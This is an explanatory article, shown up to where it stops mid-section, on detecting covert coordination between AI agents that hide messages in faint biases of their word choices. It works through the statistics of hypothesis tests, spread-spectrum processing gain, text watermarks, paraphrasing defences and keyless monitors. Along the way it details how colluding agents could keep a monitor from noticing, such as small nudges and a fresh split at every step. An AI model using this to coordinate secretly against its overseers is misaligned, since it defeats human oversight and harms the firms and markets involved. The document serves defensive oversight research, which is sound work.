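# Detecting covert coordination spread thinly across many AI outputs

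## The problem and the statistics it needs

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for a person or a firm, such as ordering stock or negotiating a price. Agents can work together in ways their owners never intended, and they can hide it. One way is to bias their choice of words so slightly that no single output looks unusual, while a partner who adds up the bias across thousands of words can recover a message. Spread-spectrum radio, which can hide a transmission in background noise, works on the same principle. Whether an overseer can detect such a signal is largely a statistical question that depends on how faint the bias is, how much text the overseer has, and how well the overseer knows what honest text would have looked like.

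Suppose two suppliers compete for the same contracts, and each runs an agent on a procurement platform. The agents have good reasons to write to each other, perhaps about a warehouse their firms share, and for some weeks they exchange confirmations, delivery windows and apologies for delays. A reviewer who reads any one message finds nothing odd. But one agent has been choosing "delivery" over "shipment", or "by Friday" over "before Friday", slightly more or less often than it otherwise would, in a pattern that only the other agent can reconstruct. Over several thousand words, the pattern encodes an instruction to bid high on the next tender.

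The infrastructure for this case exists. *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (Linux Foundation, 2026) reports that by April 2026 more than 150 organisations supported Agent2Agent, an open standard for messages between agents, and that firms in supply chain, finance and insurance were running it in production. The supporters include direct competitors, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) uses a procurement example much like the one above. In that example, collusion is hard to police because every bid looks defensible and the platform's operator can see only the messages, the tool calls and their timing, not the inside of the suppliers' models.

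Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, built a small market of this kind, with three sellers and three buyers. In some runs, the experimenter gave two sellers a private code in which the first letter of one seller's market remarks signaled to the other whether to hold or lower its price. An AI monitor that read only that seller's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets, including the 20 that contained the code. It missed the code even though a single letter carried the whole instruction, rather than the instruction being spread thinly across many messages.

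### How a model chooses its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. Many systems then drop the least likely tokens, for instance by keeping only the smallest set that together holds 90 percent of the probability. The program draws one token at random, appends it to the text, and repeats the process, so the same prompt can lead to many different texts. The honest baseline is the distribution of outputs that the agents would produce if they were not colluding.

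A sender can hide a signal in the random draw. Suppose that at some step two wordings are equally good and each has a probability of 50 percent. If the sender adds 0.02 to the score of one and subtracts 0.02 from the other (at a temperature of 1), the probabilities become 51 and 49 percent. This adjustment is called the nudge, written δ. Either wording would seem normal to any reader. Developers already use similar biases for a benign purpose. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a watermark that identifies machine-written text. It alters only the sampling step and preserves the quality of the text, yet a detector can find it with high accuracy.

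A model's output has less room to hide a signal than the size of its vocabulary suggests. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at an average step. For open-weight models further trained to follow instructions or reason at length, it was 1.23 to 1.31 on science and mathematics questions. On story writing, one model's branching factor was about 4 before such training and about 2.2 after it. A factor of 1.23 corresponds to 0.3 bits of randomness per token, so most steps leave no real choice of token, and a signal has to use the minority of steps that offer one. Even so, 1,000 such tokens contain roughly 300 bits of randomness, far more than a pair of bidders would need to coordinate. Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor tends to fall as a text goes on and rises again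 when unexpected information arrives. An exchange of many short messages, each containing something unexpected, may therefore offer more freedom per word than one long document.

### Prisoners, a warden and secret collusion

The standard picture of hidden communication comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, planning an escape. They are in separate cells and can communicate only through letters that the warden reads. If the warden sees any sign of a hidden message, the letters stop and the plan fails. Encryption does not help them, because a page of cipher would itself look suspicious. They need steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking material so that nobody suspects it exists.

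In the procurement case, the sending agent is Alice, its partner is Bob and the overseer is the warden. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) adds the assumption, taken from cryptography, that the warden understands the whole method except for a secret that Alice and Bob share. When the message is hidden in word choices, that secret is a key that determines which tokens are favoured at each step, so the partner is a keyed receiver and the overseer is a keyless monitor. A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active one can also alter them. For example, a postal censor in the last century changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

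*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) applied this picture to language models. It defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. In secret collusion, two or more agents coordinate against the interests of their overseers and hide that they are doing so. To illustrate the incentive, suppose collusion is worth 10 to the agents and the penalty for being caught is 20. Honest agents gain nothing extra, open colluders end at −10, and secret colluders keep the 10 if they stay undetected. With these numbers, a monitor that caught secret colluders more than half the time would make honesty the better policy. Motwani and colleagues stress that secret collusion doesn't require an intention to deceive; training towards a badly specified goal could be enough. How far actual models do this is a separate question.

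### Detection as a choice between two hypotheses

Cachin treats the warden's task (here, the monitor's) as a hypothesis test. Given some text, the monitor must decide whether it came from the honest baseline, P₀, or from the colluding distribution, P₁, which describes what the agents write when they are signalling.

The test can flag honest cases or miss colluding ones, so it takes two numbers to describe its performance. The false-positive rate, α, is the share of honest cases that the test flags. Power, also called recall, is the share of colluding cases that it flags. Neither number is enough on its own. Denamganaï's message-reading monitor flagged no honest markets, but its power was zero. A second monitor, which read every seller's messages, flagged 9 of the 10 markets in which nobody colluded. A monitor that ignored the text and flagged 5 percent of cases at random would have a false-positive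 rate of 5 percent and a power of 5 percent. A test is therefore useful only to the extent that its power exceeds its false-positive rate. In practice, overseers have to fix the false-positive rate first and keep it low. Even at 1 percent, a platform that tests 10,000 honest pairs accuses about 100 of them.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the most powerful test for any chosen false-positive rate. The test compares the probability of the observed text under P₁ and under P₀, and flags the text when the ratio exceeds a threshold. This assumes exact knowledge of both distributions, which is more than a real monitor is likely to have. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that the honest baseline cannot be obtained for the written reasoning of language models. Collecting clean samples requires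 already knowing which samples are clean, and what is normal for one model may not be normal for another. The assumption is still useful, because whatever defeats a monitor with perfect knowledge also defeats one with less.

Cachin also warns that the mathematics is only as good as its baseline, meaning its description of what honest agents write. For example, encrypted messages would be perfectly hidden if honest messages were strings of random bits, but no warden would let prisoners send random bits.

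### Three facts about what any test can achieve

Two measures of the difference between P₀ and P₁ do most of the work. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible outputs x:

TV = ½ Σ |P₀(x) − P₁(x)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any one set of outputs. Relative entropy is the average, under the honest baseline, of the logarithm of the probability ratio:

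D = Σ P₀(x) ln [P₀(x) / P₁(x)]

It too is 0 only when the distributions are identical, but it has no upper limit.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) applies three standard facts about these measures to a radio version of the prisoners' problem, in which Alice hides a weak transmission in noise.

A test's power is at most its false-positive rate plus the total variation between P₀ and P₁. Every test flags some set of outputs. Its false-positive rate is the probability of that set under P₀, and its power is the probability of the same set under P₁. These two probabilities differ by at most the total variation. If the total variation is 0.1, no test with a false-positive rate of 5 percent can catch more than 15 percent of colluders.

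Total variation is awkward to compute for long texts, because there is no simple rule for combining the values from many observations. Pinsker's inequality gets round this by bounding it with relative entropy:

TV ≤ √(D / 2)

And relative entropy adds up over independent observations. If one observation contributes D, then n of them contribute nD. Tokens in a text are not independent, since each depends on those before it, but a similar rule holds: one adds the average relative entropy of each step given the text so far. Putting the pieces together for n independent observations gives

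power ≤ α + √(nD / 2)

This is an upper limit, and a real test may do much worse. In the opposite direction, Stein's lemma, which both Cachin and Bash and colleagues cite, shows that with the false-positive rate fixed, the best test's chance of missing the colluders eventually shrinks exponentially as observations accumulate, at a rate equal to D. So enough independent data will expose the pair if D is above zero and the monitor knows both distributions, but no amount of data will expose them if D is zero.

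### A coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time

A coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time has the same bias that the nudge of 0.02 gave to a pair of equally good words. The relative entropy between this coin and a fair one is about 0.0002 per toss. The best test for telling them apart is to count heads, and the table shows how well this works with a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

| Tosses | Extra heads expected from the biased coin | Typical chance variation (one standard deviation) | Ceiling on power | Power of the best test |
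|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 15% | about 7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 37% | about 16% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | none | about 64% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 158 | none | over 99.99% |

In 100 tosses, a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time gives one extra head on average, while chance alone shifts the count by about five, so the test is barely better than accusing people at random. The expected excess grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but chance variation grows only with its square root, so the excess eventually becomes detectable. By 100,000 tosses it is more than six standard deviations. (From 10,000 tosses on, the formula's ceiling exceeds 100 percent and no longer rules anything out.) Catching the biased coin 80 percent of the time takes about 15,500 tosses. Relative entropy falls with the square of a small bias, so a coin that lands heads 50.5 percent of the time takes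 four times as many, about 62,000.

People have run a very similar experiment. A physical model of coin tossing predicts that, because tossed coins wobble, they land on the side they started from about 51 percent of the time. In an earlier test of this prediction, two people made 20,000 tosses each and got 10,231 and 10,014 same-side landings, which was judged ambiguous evidence. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, then collected 350,757 tosses, of which 178,079, or 50.8 percent, landed on the starting side. That is about 2,700 more than half, or about nine standard deviations, which leaves no reasonable doubt that the bias exists. For comparison, one coin in their collection was tossed only 100 times and came up heads 48 times, which was compatible with a true rate anywhere from 38 to 58 percent.

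Combining evidence from many sources can hide differences between them. In their data, individual tossers ranged from 48.7 to 60.1 percent, so the average of 50.8 percent describes the group and not necessarily any person in it.

### Reading, detecting and decoding

Unlike the coin tester, who knows to count heads, an overseer of AI agents usually doesn't know what to count. Suppose the sender and its partner share a secret list of the side the coin will favour on each toss, in random order, with heads favoured about half the time. After 100,000 tosses, the partner finds that the coin matches the list 51 percent of the time, and can be as sure of this as the tester was. A monitor without the list counts heads and finds 50 percent, however many tosses it counts. Engineers use the term "processing gain" for the advantage the partner gets by using the key, here the list, to combine many weak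 observations.

A hidden signal raises three separate questions: whether the partner can read it, whether a monitor can tell that it exists, and whether the monitor can decode the message. With an ordinary encrypted email, the recipient can read it and everyone can see that it exists, but an outsider cannot decode it. With a perfectly hidden message, where the relative entropy between honest and colluding text is zero, the partner can still read it, but the monitor's power never exceeds its false-positive rate. The case that matters most for oversight falls between these two. There, a monitor finds that the word choices depart from the honest baseline but does not learn what they mean. Ghanem's detector is aimed at this case.

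How much the overseer needs to learn depends on what it intends to do. Simmons's warden acts on any sign of a hidden message, so he does not need to know the escape plan. A platform that only wants to separate two bidders also needs only to detect a message. An authority that has to prove which tender they fixed will probably need the message's content as well, or other evidence of what the bidders did with it.

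## How a faint bias becomes a readable message

Radio engineers used a shared key in this way long before language models existed. In direct-sequence spread spectrum, a transmitter sends each bit as a long run of weak pulses, called chips, instead of one strong pulse. The signs of the pulses follow a secret pattern of pluses and minuses that looks random. The transmitter sends the pattern unchanged for a 1 and flips every sign for a 0. The Swiss inventor Gustav Guanella proposed an early version as a "means for and method of secret signals".

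The receiver has the same pattern. It multiplies each incoming pulse by the matching sign and adds up the results. For a 1, every pulse then contributes a small positive amount. The background noise has no relation to the pattern, so after the multiplication it is still positive about as often as negative, and most of it cancels. If each pulse has strength a and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, then after n pulses

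total signal = n·a

typical noise = σ·√n

signal-to-noise ratio = (n·a)² / (n·σ²) = n·(a² / σ²)

The ratio compares powers, which are squares of strengths, and it is n times the ratio for a single pulse. That factor of n is the processing gain. Engineers usually give it in decibels, as 10 log₁₀ n, so a thousandfold gain is 30 dB. If each pulse is a tenth as strong as the noise, its signal-to-noise ratio is 0.01, or −20 dB, and nobody could read a bit from it. Adding 1,000 pulses raises the ratio to +10 dB, where the signal is about three times the typical noise.

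Spreading a signal over many weak pulses keeps any single pulse from standing out. A receiver who adds up the pulses using the wrong pattern gets a sum near zero. Spreading doesn't save the sender energy, because against ordinary random noise, 1,000 weak pulses need the same total energy as one strong pulse that a receiver could read equally well.

### From pulses to tokens

In text, each token serves as a pulse. At every step, the sender uses the key to split the vocabulary at random into a favoured half and a disfavoured half. The sender adds δ to the scores of the favoured tokens, subtracts δ from the others, and draws a token as usual. Swapping the halves sends the opposite bit.

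Let bᵢ be +1 if token i is favoured and −1 if it is not. At a temperature of 1, a small nudge changes the token's probability from pᵢ to approximately

qᵢ ≈ pᵢ · [1 + δ(bᵢ − b̄)], where b̄ = Σ pⱼbⱼ

Here b̄ measures how much of the honest probability fell on favoured tokens. The partner gives each token it sees a score of b − b̄. It subtracts b̄ because a favoured token is weak evidence when nearly all the likely tokens were favoured.

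In honest text this score averages zero, with a variance of 1 − b̄². In nudged text its average is δ(1 − b̄²). Over many random splits, b̄² averages Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens. So for each token

average signal = δ(1 − Σp²)

noise variance = 1 − Σp²

signal-to-noise ratio = δ²(1 − Σp²)

and n tokens multiply the ratio by n, as in radio. The score is also a close approximation to the logarithm of the probability ratio in the Neyman-Pearson test, so no other use of the key would do much better.

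*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (Lee, Jeong and Liu, 2026) derives the same relations for a watermark in machine-generated speech. In its derivation, the signal grows in proportion to the nudge, δ, the relative entropy grows with the square of δ, and the detector's score grows with the square root of the length. Like the derivation in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), it divides δ by the temperature. A lower temperature therefore strengthens a given nudge, but it also makes the text more predictable, which makes the sender's task harder.

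1 − Σp² is the chance that two independent draws from the honest distribution would give different tokens. It is 0.5 for two equally likely tokens. For a token with a probability of 0.99 and one alternative, it is about 0.02, so the same nudge carries about 25 times less signal. The sender can do little about this, because a small change to the scores hardly affects the probability of a token the model is almost certain to choose. *QuantileMark* (2026) gives a related limit for a different type of watermark, where a token cannot carry more hidden information than its surprisal, −log₂ p. That is about half a bit for a token with a probability of 0.7, and about a hundredth of a bit for one at 0.99.

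### An example with a nudge of 0.05

Suppose that at each step the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and ten others 0.03 each, with the ten split evenly between the favoured and unfavoured halves. A nudge of δ = 0.05 raises the leading token's probability to about 0.71 when it is favoured and lowers it to about 0.69 when it is not.

The squared probabilities sum to 0.49 + 10 × 0.0009 = 0.499, so 1 − Σp² = 0.501. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 0.0025 × 0.501, or about 0.00125 per token. That is −29 dB, well below the ratio for the single radio pulse.

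To read a bit, the partner checks whether its sum is positive or negative. It makes a mistake when chance variation outweighs the signal. To keep the error rate at 0.1 percent, the signal must be 3.09 standard deviations, which means a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.09², or 9.55. Each token contributes 0.00125, so this takes about 7,600 tokens. Over that many tokens, the signal adds up to about 190 and the standard deviation is about 62, which gives the required ratio of about 3.1. The processing gain is 10 log₁₀ 7,600, or about 39 dB, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio from −29 dB to roughly +10 dB.

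Establishing that a signal is present takes about twice as much text as reading a bit. For a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the partner needs a threshold of 3.09 standard deviations, and for a power of 90 percent the expected sum must lie another 1.28 above that. The total is 4.37, and its square, 19.1, gives a length of about 15,000 tokens. Detection takes more text because the partner has to distinguish the signal from zero. A partner reading a bit assumes a message exists and only has to distinguish +190 from −190, which are twice as far apart.

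One bit takes 7,600 tokens, or about 150 messages of 50 tokens each. The number of tokens needed depends heavily on the nudge and the text, as the following calculations from the same formula show.

| Nudge and text | Tokens per bit (0.1% error) | Tokens to establish presence |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1, text as in the example | 1,900 | 3,800 |
| δ = 0.05, text as in the example | 7,600 | 15,000 |
| δ = 0.02, text as in the example | 48,000 | 95,000 |
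| δ = 0.05, one step in five as in the example, the rest fixed | 38,000 | 76,000 |
| δ = 0.05, every step a choice between 0.99 and 0.01 | 193,000 | 386,000 |

Halving the nudge quadruples the length, as halving the bias did for the coin.

These figures flatter the partner in one respect. To compute b̄ it needs the honest probability of every token, so it has to run the sender's model on everything the sender had read, including any private instructions. A partner that can't do this can still count favoured tokens. In the example it would find 51.25 percent of them instead of 50. Counting yields a ratio of only δ²(1 − Σp²)² per token, which roughly doubles the length, to about 15,000 tokens per bit. The penalty is worse in uneven text. When only one step in five offers a choice, counting takes about 380,000 tokens per bit instead of 38,000, because the predictable tokens add noise to the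 count and no signal. (A partner that could guess which steps were open would land somewhere in between.)

### What watermarks have measured

Developers use the same statistics openly to watermark text, with a detector reading the signal instead of a partner. Their measurements are the best available check on the arithmetic, though most of their nudges are far stronger than 0.05.

The standard design comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A "green list" holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary, and the model adds a bonus to the score of every green token. With half the vocabulary green, a bonus of 2 is the same as a nudge of ±1, since adding a constant to all scores changes nothing. The detector counts the green tokens, G, among T tokens and computes

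z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds chance. With γ at one half and a bonus of 2, 200-token outputs from the model OPT-1.3B contained 159.5 green tokens on average, against 100 expected by chance, for a z-score of 8.4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, for a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, and caught 98.4 percent of the outputs. The misses were mainly low-entropy texts, often passages the model had memorised. The detector caught every output in the three-quarters with the highest entropy.

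*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) used a different type of keyed watermark and reports that it was harder to detect in conversational text. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the test detected only about a quarter of an instruction-following model's replies. The median reply was about 100 tokens long.

Newer watermarks carry a message, such as a user's identifier, so tests of them measure something close to the partner's task. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested a scheme called MajorMark+ in *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2025), then targeted shorter texts in *XMARK* (2026). Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues made every token carry a little of every bit in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), using settings chosen to leave text quality almost unchanged. The first two schemes used a bonus of 2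 in the tests below.

| Scheme | Text | Bits | Tokens | Tokens per bit | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MajorMark+ (Xu and colleagues) | News continuation | 32 | 500 | 16 | 97.8% |
| MajorMark+ | News continuation | 64 | 500 | 8 | 87.0% |
| XMARK (Xu and colleagues) | News continuation | 8 | 150 | 19 | 98.8% |
| XMARK | News continuation | 64 | 1,000 | 16 | 93.0% |
| XMARK | Stories | 8 | 150 | 19 | 75.5% |
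| XMARK | News summaries | 8 | 150 | 19 | 74.8% |
| Every bit in every token (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Answers to questions | 32 | 500 | 16 | over 90% |

Guessing would get 50 percent of the bits right. At 97.8 percent accuracy per bit, all 32 bits would be correct only about half the time if errors were independent.

XMARK's accuracy fell from 98.8 percent on news continuations to 74.8 percent on summaries. If a normally distributed sum decided each bit, that drop would mean about 11 times less signal-to-noise at the same nudge and length. The continuations came from a base model, and the summaries and stories from its chat-trained version. The drop fits Yang and colleagues' finding that such training leaves fewer plausible next tokens. The method can still work on newer models. With a bonus of 3, MajorMark+ recovered 98.5 percent of the bits in 32-bit messages from 500 tokens of Qwen3-8B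 output and 99.8 percent from Llama-3.1-8B.

Scaling XMARK's best short-text result of 19 tokens per bit to the example gives about 7,500 tokens per bit, because reducing the nudge from ±1 to ±0.05 makes it 20 times weaker and the text must then be 400 times longer. This is close to the derivation's 7,600, but partly by coincidence. XMARK's error rate was higher than 0.1 percent, its texts had different probabilities, and the formula holds only for small nudges. Still, both the measured watermarks and the derivation indicate that a faint signal needs thousands of tokens per bit.

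*DERMARK* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) varies the amount of text used to hold each bit. It uses the model's probabilities and a normal approximation to estimate when a stretch of text is long enough to hold one bit, so predictable passages get longer stretches. On the quarter of prompts where an older fixed-length method did worst, *DERMARK* needed at least four fewer tokens per bit for the same accuracy.

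Gloaguen and colleagues point out that most earlier tests of message-carrying watermarks measured accuracy only on text known to contain a message. The decoders in those tests would return random bits if given ordinary text. Gloaguen and colleagues propose counting a bit as read only if it is correct and statistically significant at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A colluding agent must also distinguish messages from random bits if its partner signals only some of the time.

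The usual z-score flags more unmarked text than its nominal false-positive rate implies, according to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Gloaguen and colleagues found badly calibrated rates in two earlier schemes when they ran them on human-written news. One cause is repetition. If a stock phrase happens to contain a green token, every repeat adds to the count without adding new evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

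Calibration matters more when the signal is faint. In the 200-token test, the detector's threshold was 64 percent green. In the running example, a partner counting favoured tokens would need about 30,000 tokens to establish that a signal is present, and the threshold would be only 50.9 percent. A few overused phrases could push honest text past that. If the partner discards repeats, an exchange full of formulaic confirmations gives it fewer tokens to count than the word count suggests.

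### What rewriting does to the signal

The platform could try to destroy this faint signal by editing every message in transit, or by having another model reword it, as the postal censor did with the telegram. How much this helps depends on how many nudged tokens survive.

Suppose an editor who doesn't know the key replaces a fraction r of the tokens at random. A replaced token contributes as much noise as before and, on average, no signal. The total signal is multiplied by (1 − r) and the signal-to-noise ratio by (1 − r)², so the partner can make up the loss by collecting 1/(1 − r)² times as much text.

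Each bit needs more text if the split at each step depends on the preceding token as well as the key. The partner then needs both tokens intact to work out which half was favoured. Both survive with probability (1 − r)², so the length grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r)⁴. Many watermarks use two or three preceding tokens, and with three the factor becomes 1/(1 − r)⁸. For the running example, this gives the following lengths per bit.

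| Share of tokens replaced | Split set by key alone | Split also set by one preceding token | Split also set by three preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,600 | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| 10% | 9,400 | 11,600 | 17,700 |
| 20% | 11,900 | 18,600 | 45,000 |
| 50% | 30,500 | 122,000 | 2 million |
| 90% | 760,000 | 76 million | 760 billion |

Light editing therefore does little against a sender whose split depends on the key alone. Replacing half the words of every message would only quadruple the text the partner needs. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) proves that a fixed split is twice as robust to edits as one set by the preceding token. However, a fixed split favours the same words throughout, which a monitor without the key may notice.

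An example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues roughly matches the rule. They imagine a text of 1,000 green tokens, where the preceding token sets each green list, and an editor who changes 200 tokens without knowing the lists. About 200 tokens turn red, counting both the changed tokens and their neighbours. The excess of green tokens over chance falls from 500 to 300, or 60 percent of its original value. The rule gives (1 − 0.2)², or 64 percent. An editor who knew the lists could turn 400 tokens red, so the key is as useful to an active overseer as to the partner.

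Gloaguen and colleagues provide a test on real edits. They deleted words from texts of 250 to 350 tokens that carried 32-bit messages, using a split usually set by the three preceding tokens. With 10 percent of the words gone, the decoder got 70.7 percent of the bits right, and at 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent it got 63.2, 57.9, 54.1 and 52.5. Converted to standard deviations, the signal at those four levels was 62, 37, 19 and 12 percent of its strength at the first. A signal that shrinks as (1 − r)⁴ would have fallen to 62, 37, 20 and 10 percent. (The match is a little lucky, since deleting a word removes its noise too.)

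The assumption of random, scattered replacement fails in several ways. The most important for an overseer is that a capable paraphraser changes the wording and the order together, so few runs of the original tokens survive. When Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini paraphrase the same texts, the decoder got 50.9 percent of the bits right, barely better than guessing. All the other schemes they tested did equally badly.

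Human paraphrasers seem to be less thorough. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) had writers paraphrase watermarked passages by hand, and the detector still identified almost all of them once it had about 800 tokens of a writer's work. Two writers changed so little that about 250 tokens were enough. One strong paraphraser had not submitted enough text for the detector to succeed. The two results don't conflict, because this detector only had to detect a watermark, which is easier than recovering 32 bits.

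Scattered character changes can damage a watermark more than reordering sentences does. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the sentences of watermarked texts, MajorMark+ still recovered 96.7 percent of the bits, because most tokens still had the same neighbouring tokens. Altering a random tenth of the characters cut this to 81.6 percent. Changing that many characters affects about 40 percent of five-letter words, and a misspelled word breaks into different tokens.

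Other changes do less damage than the formula predicts, because the replacements are not random. When software compresses and rebuilds generated speech, it tends to replace a sound token with one of a few that sound similar. Lee and colleagues designed a watermark that treats such tokens as nearly equivalent. After eight rounds of rebuilding, they still detected it in 80.7 percent of clips at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for an ordinary green-list watermark.

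Repeating a hidden message throughout a program's code can help it survive some edits. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, hide a 24-bit identifier in choices that don't affect what a program does, such as how its variables are written. A key assigns each choice to a bit, the detector reads each bit by a vote among its choices, and an error-correcting code repairs bits that come out wrong. The method sets each choice outright, so the signal is not faint. With a tenth of the choices randomly corrupted, the detector recovered the identifier 94.1 percent of the time. In their view, no watermark of this type can survive complete regeneration by another model, because the new program keeps the old one's purpose but none of its stylistic choices.

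The same limit applies to an overseer who relies on paraphrasing. Paraphrasing can remove a signal carried by the choice between "delivery" and "shipment", but it has to preserve the message's meaning, so it will leave in place a signal carried by which delivery slot an agent offers first.

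## What a monitor without the key can detect

A monitor that doesn't alter the messages can still look for the bias in them. This takes anywhere from 15,000 tokens to an infinite amount of text, depending mainly on what the monitor knows, or can guess, about the key. These figures are for the running example, with a nudge of 0.05 and, at each step, one token with a probability of 0.7 and ten others at 0.03. They assume a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a power of 90 percent, and a monitor that knows the exact honest probability of every token. Real monitors know less, so they will generally need more text.

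### A monitor that has the key

A monitor with the key can compute the same sum as the partner, so it needs the same 15,000 tokens. A platform might find the key in an agent's stored notes, or get it from a supplier that confesses.

The figure applies when the favoured half stays the same throughout. In a real message, the halves swap whenever the bit changes, so a 1 and a 0 cancel when summed together. If the monitor knows where each bit starts, it can sum within each bit, square each sum and add the squares, so that 1s and 0s both count as evidence. Three bits, or about 23,000 tokens, are then enough for detection, and the monitor can also read the message.

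### The same words favoured everywhere

If the sender uses its key once to divide the vocabulary and keeps that division for every message, words in the favoured half, such as "delivery", will appear slightly too often. A monitor can find this excess by counting words, but without the key it has no list of the favoured words, so it needs more text to detect them.

A monitor without the key usually uses a chi-square test. It squares each word's departure from its expected count, scales the result by the chance variation in that count, and adds up the totals for all words. Squaring makes excesses and shortfalls count alike, but each extra word adds noise. With k words free to vary, text without the nudge gives a total of about k, with a standard deviation of √(2k). The nudge raises the total by n·δ²(1 − Σp²) on average, which equals the partner's signal-to-noise ratio after n tokens. The monitor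 therefore has to distinguish this increase from noise that grows with √k.

| What the monitor knows | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Which words the sender favours | 15,000 |
| Only that the bias lies among 11 words | 28,000 |
| Only that it lies among 1,000 words | 170,000 |
| Only that it lies among 10,000 words | 510,000 |

A monitor that doesn't know which words carry the signal needs less than twice as much text as one that does when there are only a few candidate words, but more than 30 times as much when there are 10,000. The monitor should start with common words, since rare ones add noise and hardly any signal.

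These lengths also assume that the halves do not swap. If they do, every word's total count will be close to normal over a long message with as many 0s as 1s. The monitor must then look for words whose frequencies rise and fall together from one stretch of text to the next, which requires even more text. A fixed division resists editing, but even with swapping, it is by far the easiest kind for an outsider to find.

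### A fresh split at every step

Detection is much harder for the monitor if the key produces a new, independent split at every step, because without the key it can observe only the average over the possible splits. If two words are equally likely, the nudge raises one of them to 52.5 percent as often as it lowers it to 47.5 percent. The average is exactly 50 percent, as it was for the coin with the secret list.

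When the probabilities are unequal, a small trace survives. Carrying the earlier approximation one step further, to terms in δ², gives the nudged probability of token i as

qᵢ ≈ pᵢ · [1 + δ(bᵢ − b̄) + δ²(b̄² − bᵢb̄)]

Now average over random splits. Both bᵢ and b̄ are positive as often as negative, so the whole term in δ disappears. In the next term, b̄² averages Σp², as before. The product bᵢb̄ averages pᵢ, because b̄ includes bᵢ itself with a weight of pᵢ, and the contributions of all the other tokens cancel. What remains is

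average qᵢ ≈ pᵢ · [1 + δ²(Σp² − pᵢ)]

Tokens with probability above Σp² become slightly rarer, and the others become slightly more common. In the example, the leading token falls from 0.7 to 0.69965, and each of the others rises from 0.03 to 0.030035. Raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.0005 would have the same effect.

The best test weights each token by its relative change, which gives the monitor a signal-to-noise ratio per token of

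δ⁴ · [Σp³ − (Σp²)²]

In the example, this is 0.00000625 × 0.0943, or about 0.0000006, compared with 0.00125 for the partner. To reach the required total of 19.1, the monitor needs about 32 million tokens, or about 650,000 messages of 50 tokens each. By then the partner could have read more than 4,000 bits. After 15,000 tokens, the partner has a 90 percent chance of detecting the signal, while the monitor's best test has a 0.14 percent chance, barely above its false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

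| Nudge and text | Partner establishes presence | Monitor without the key | Bits sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1, text as in the example | 3,800 tokens | 2 million tokens | about 1,100 |
| δ = 0.05, text as in the example | 15,000 | 32 million | about 4,300 |
| δ = 0.02, text as in the example | 95,000 | 1.3 billion | about 27,000 |
| δ = 0.05, one step in five as in the example, the rest fixed | 76,000 | 162 million | about 4,300 |
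| δ = 0.05, every step a choice between 0.99 and 0.01 | 386,000 | 322 million | about 1,700 |

As the nudge δ shrinks, the length of text the partner needs grows as 1/δ² and the length the monitor needs grows as 1/δ⁴. Halving the nudge therefore makes the partner read four times as much and the monitor sixteen times as much. The number of bits that can pass before the monitor detects the coordination grows as 1/δ², which is proportional to the square root of the length of text sent by then. This is an instance of the square root law.

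Predictable text helps the monitor a little. When every step is a choice between two options with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the partner needs 25 times as much text as in the example, while the monitor needs only 10 times as much, so fewer bits get through.

A test this sensitive also needs an accurate baseline. If the operator's sampling software ran at an effective temperature of 1.0005 for a reason unrelated to collusion, honest agents in the example would look exactly like colluding ones.

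### Guessing the key

Averaging over all the keys is the best the monitor can do only if it cannot try them one at a time. If the key comes from a short list, the monitor needs very little extra text to try every entry.

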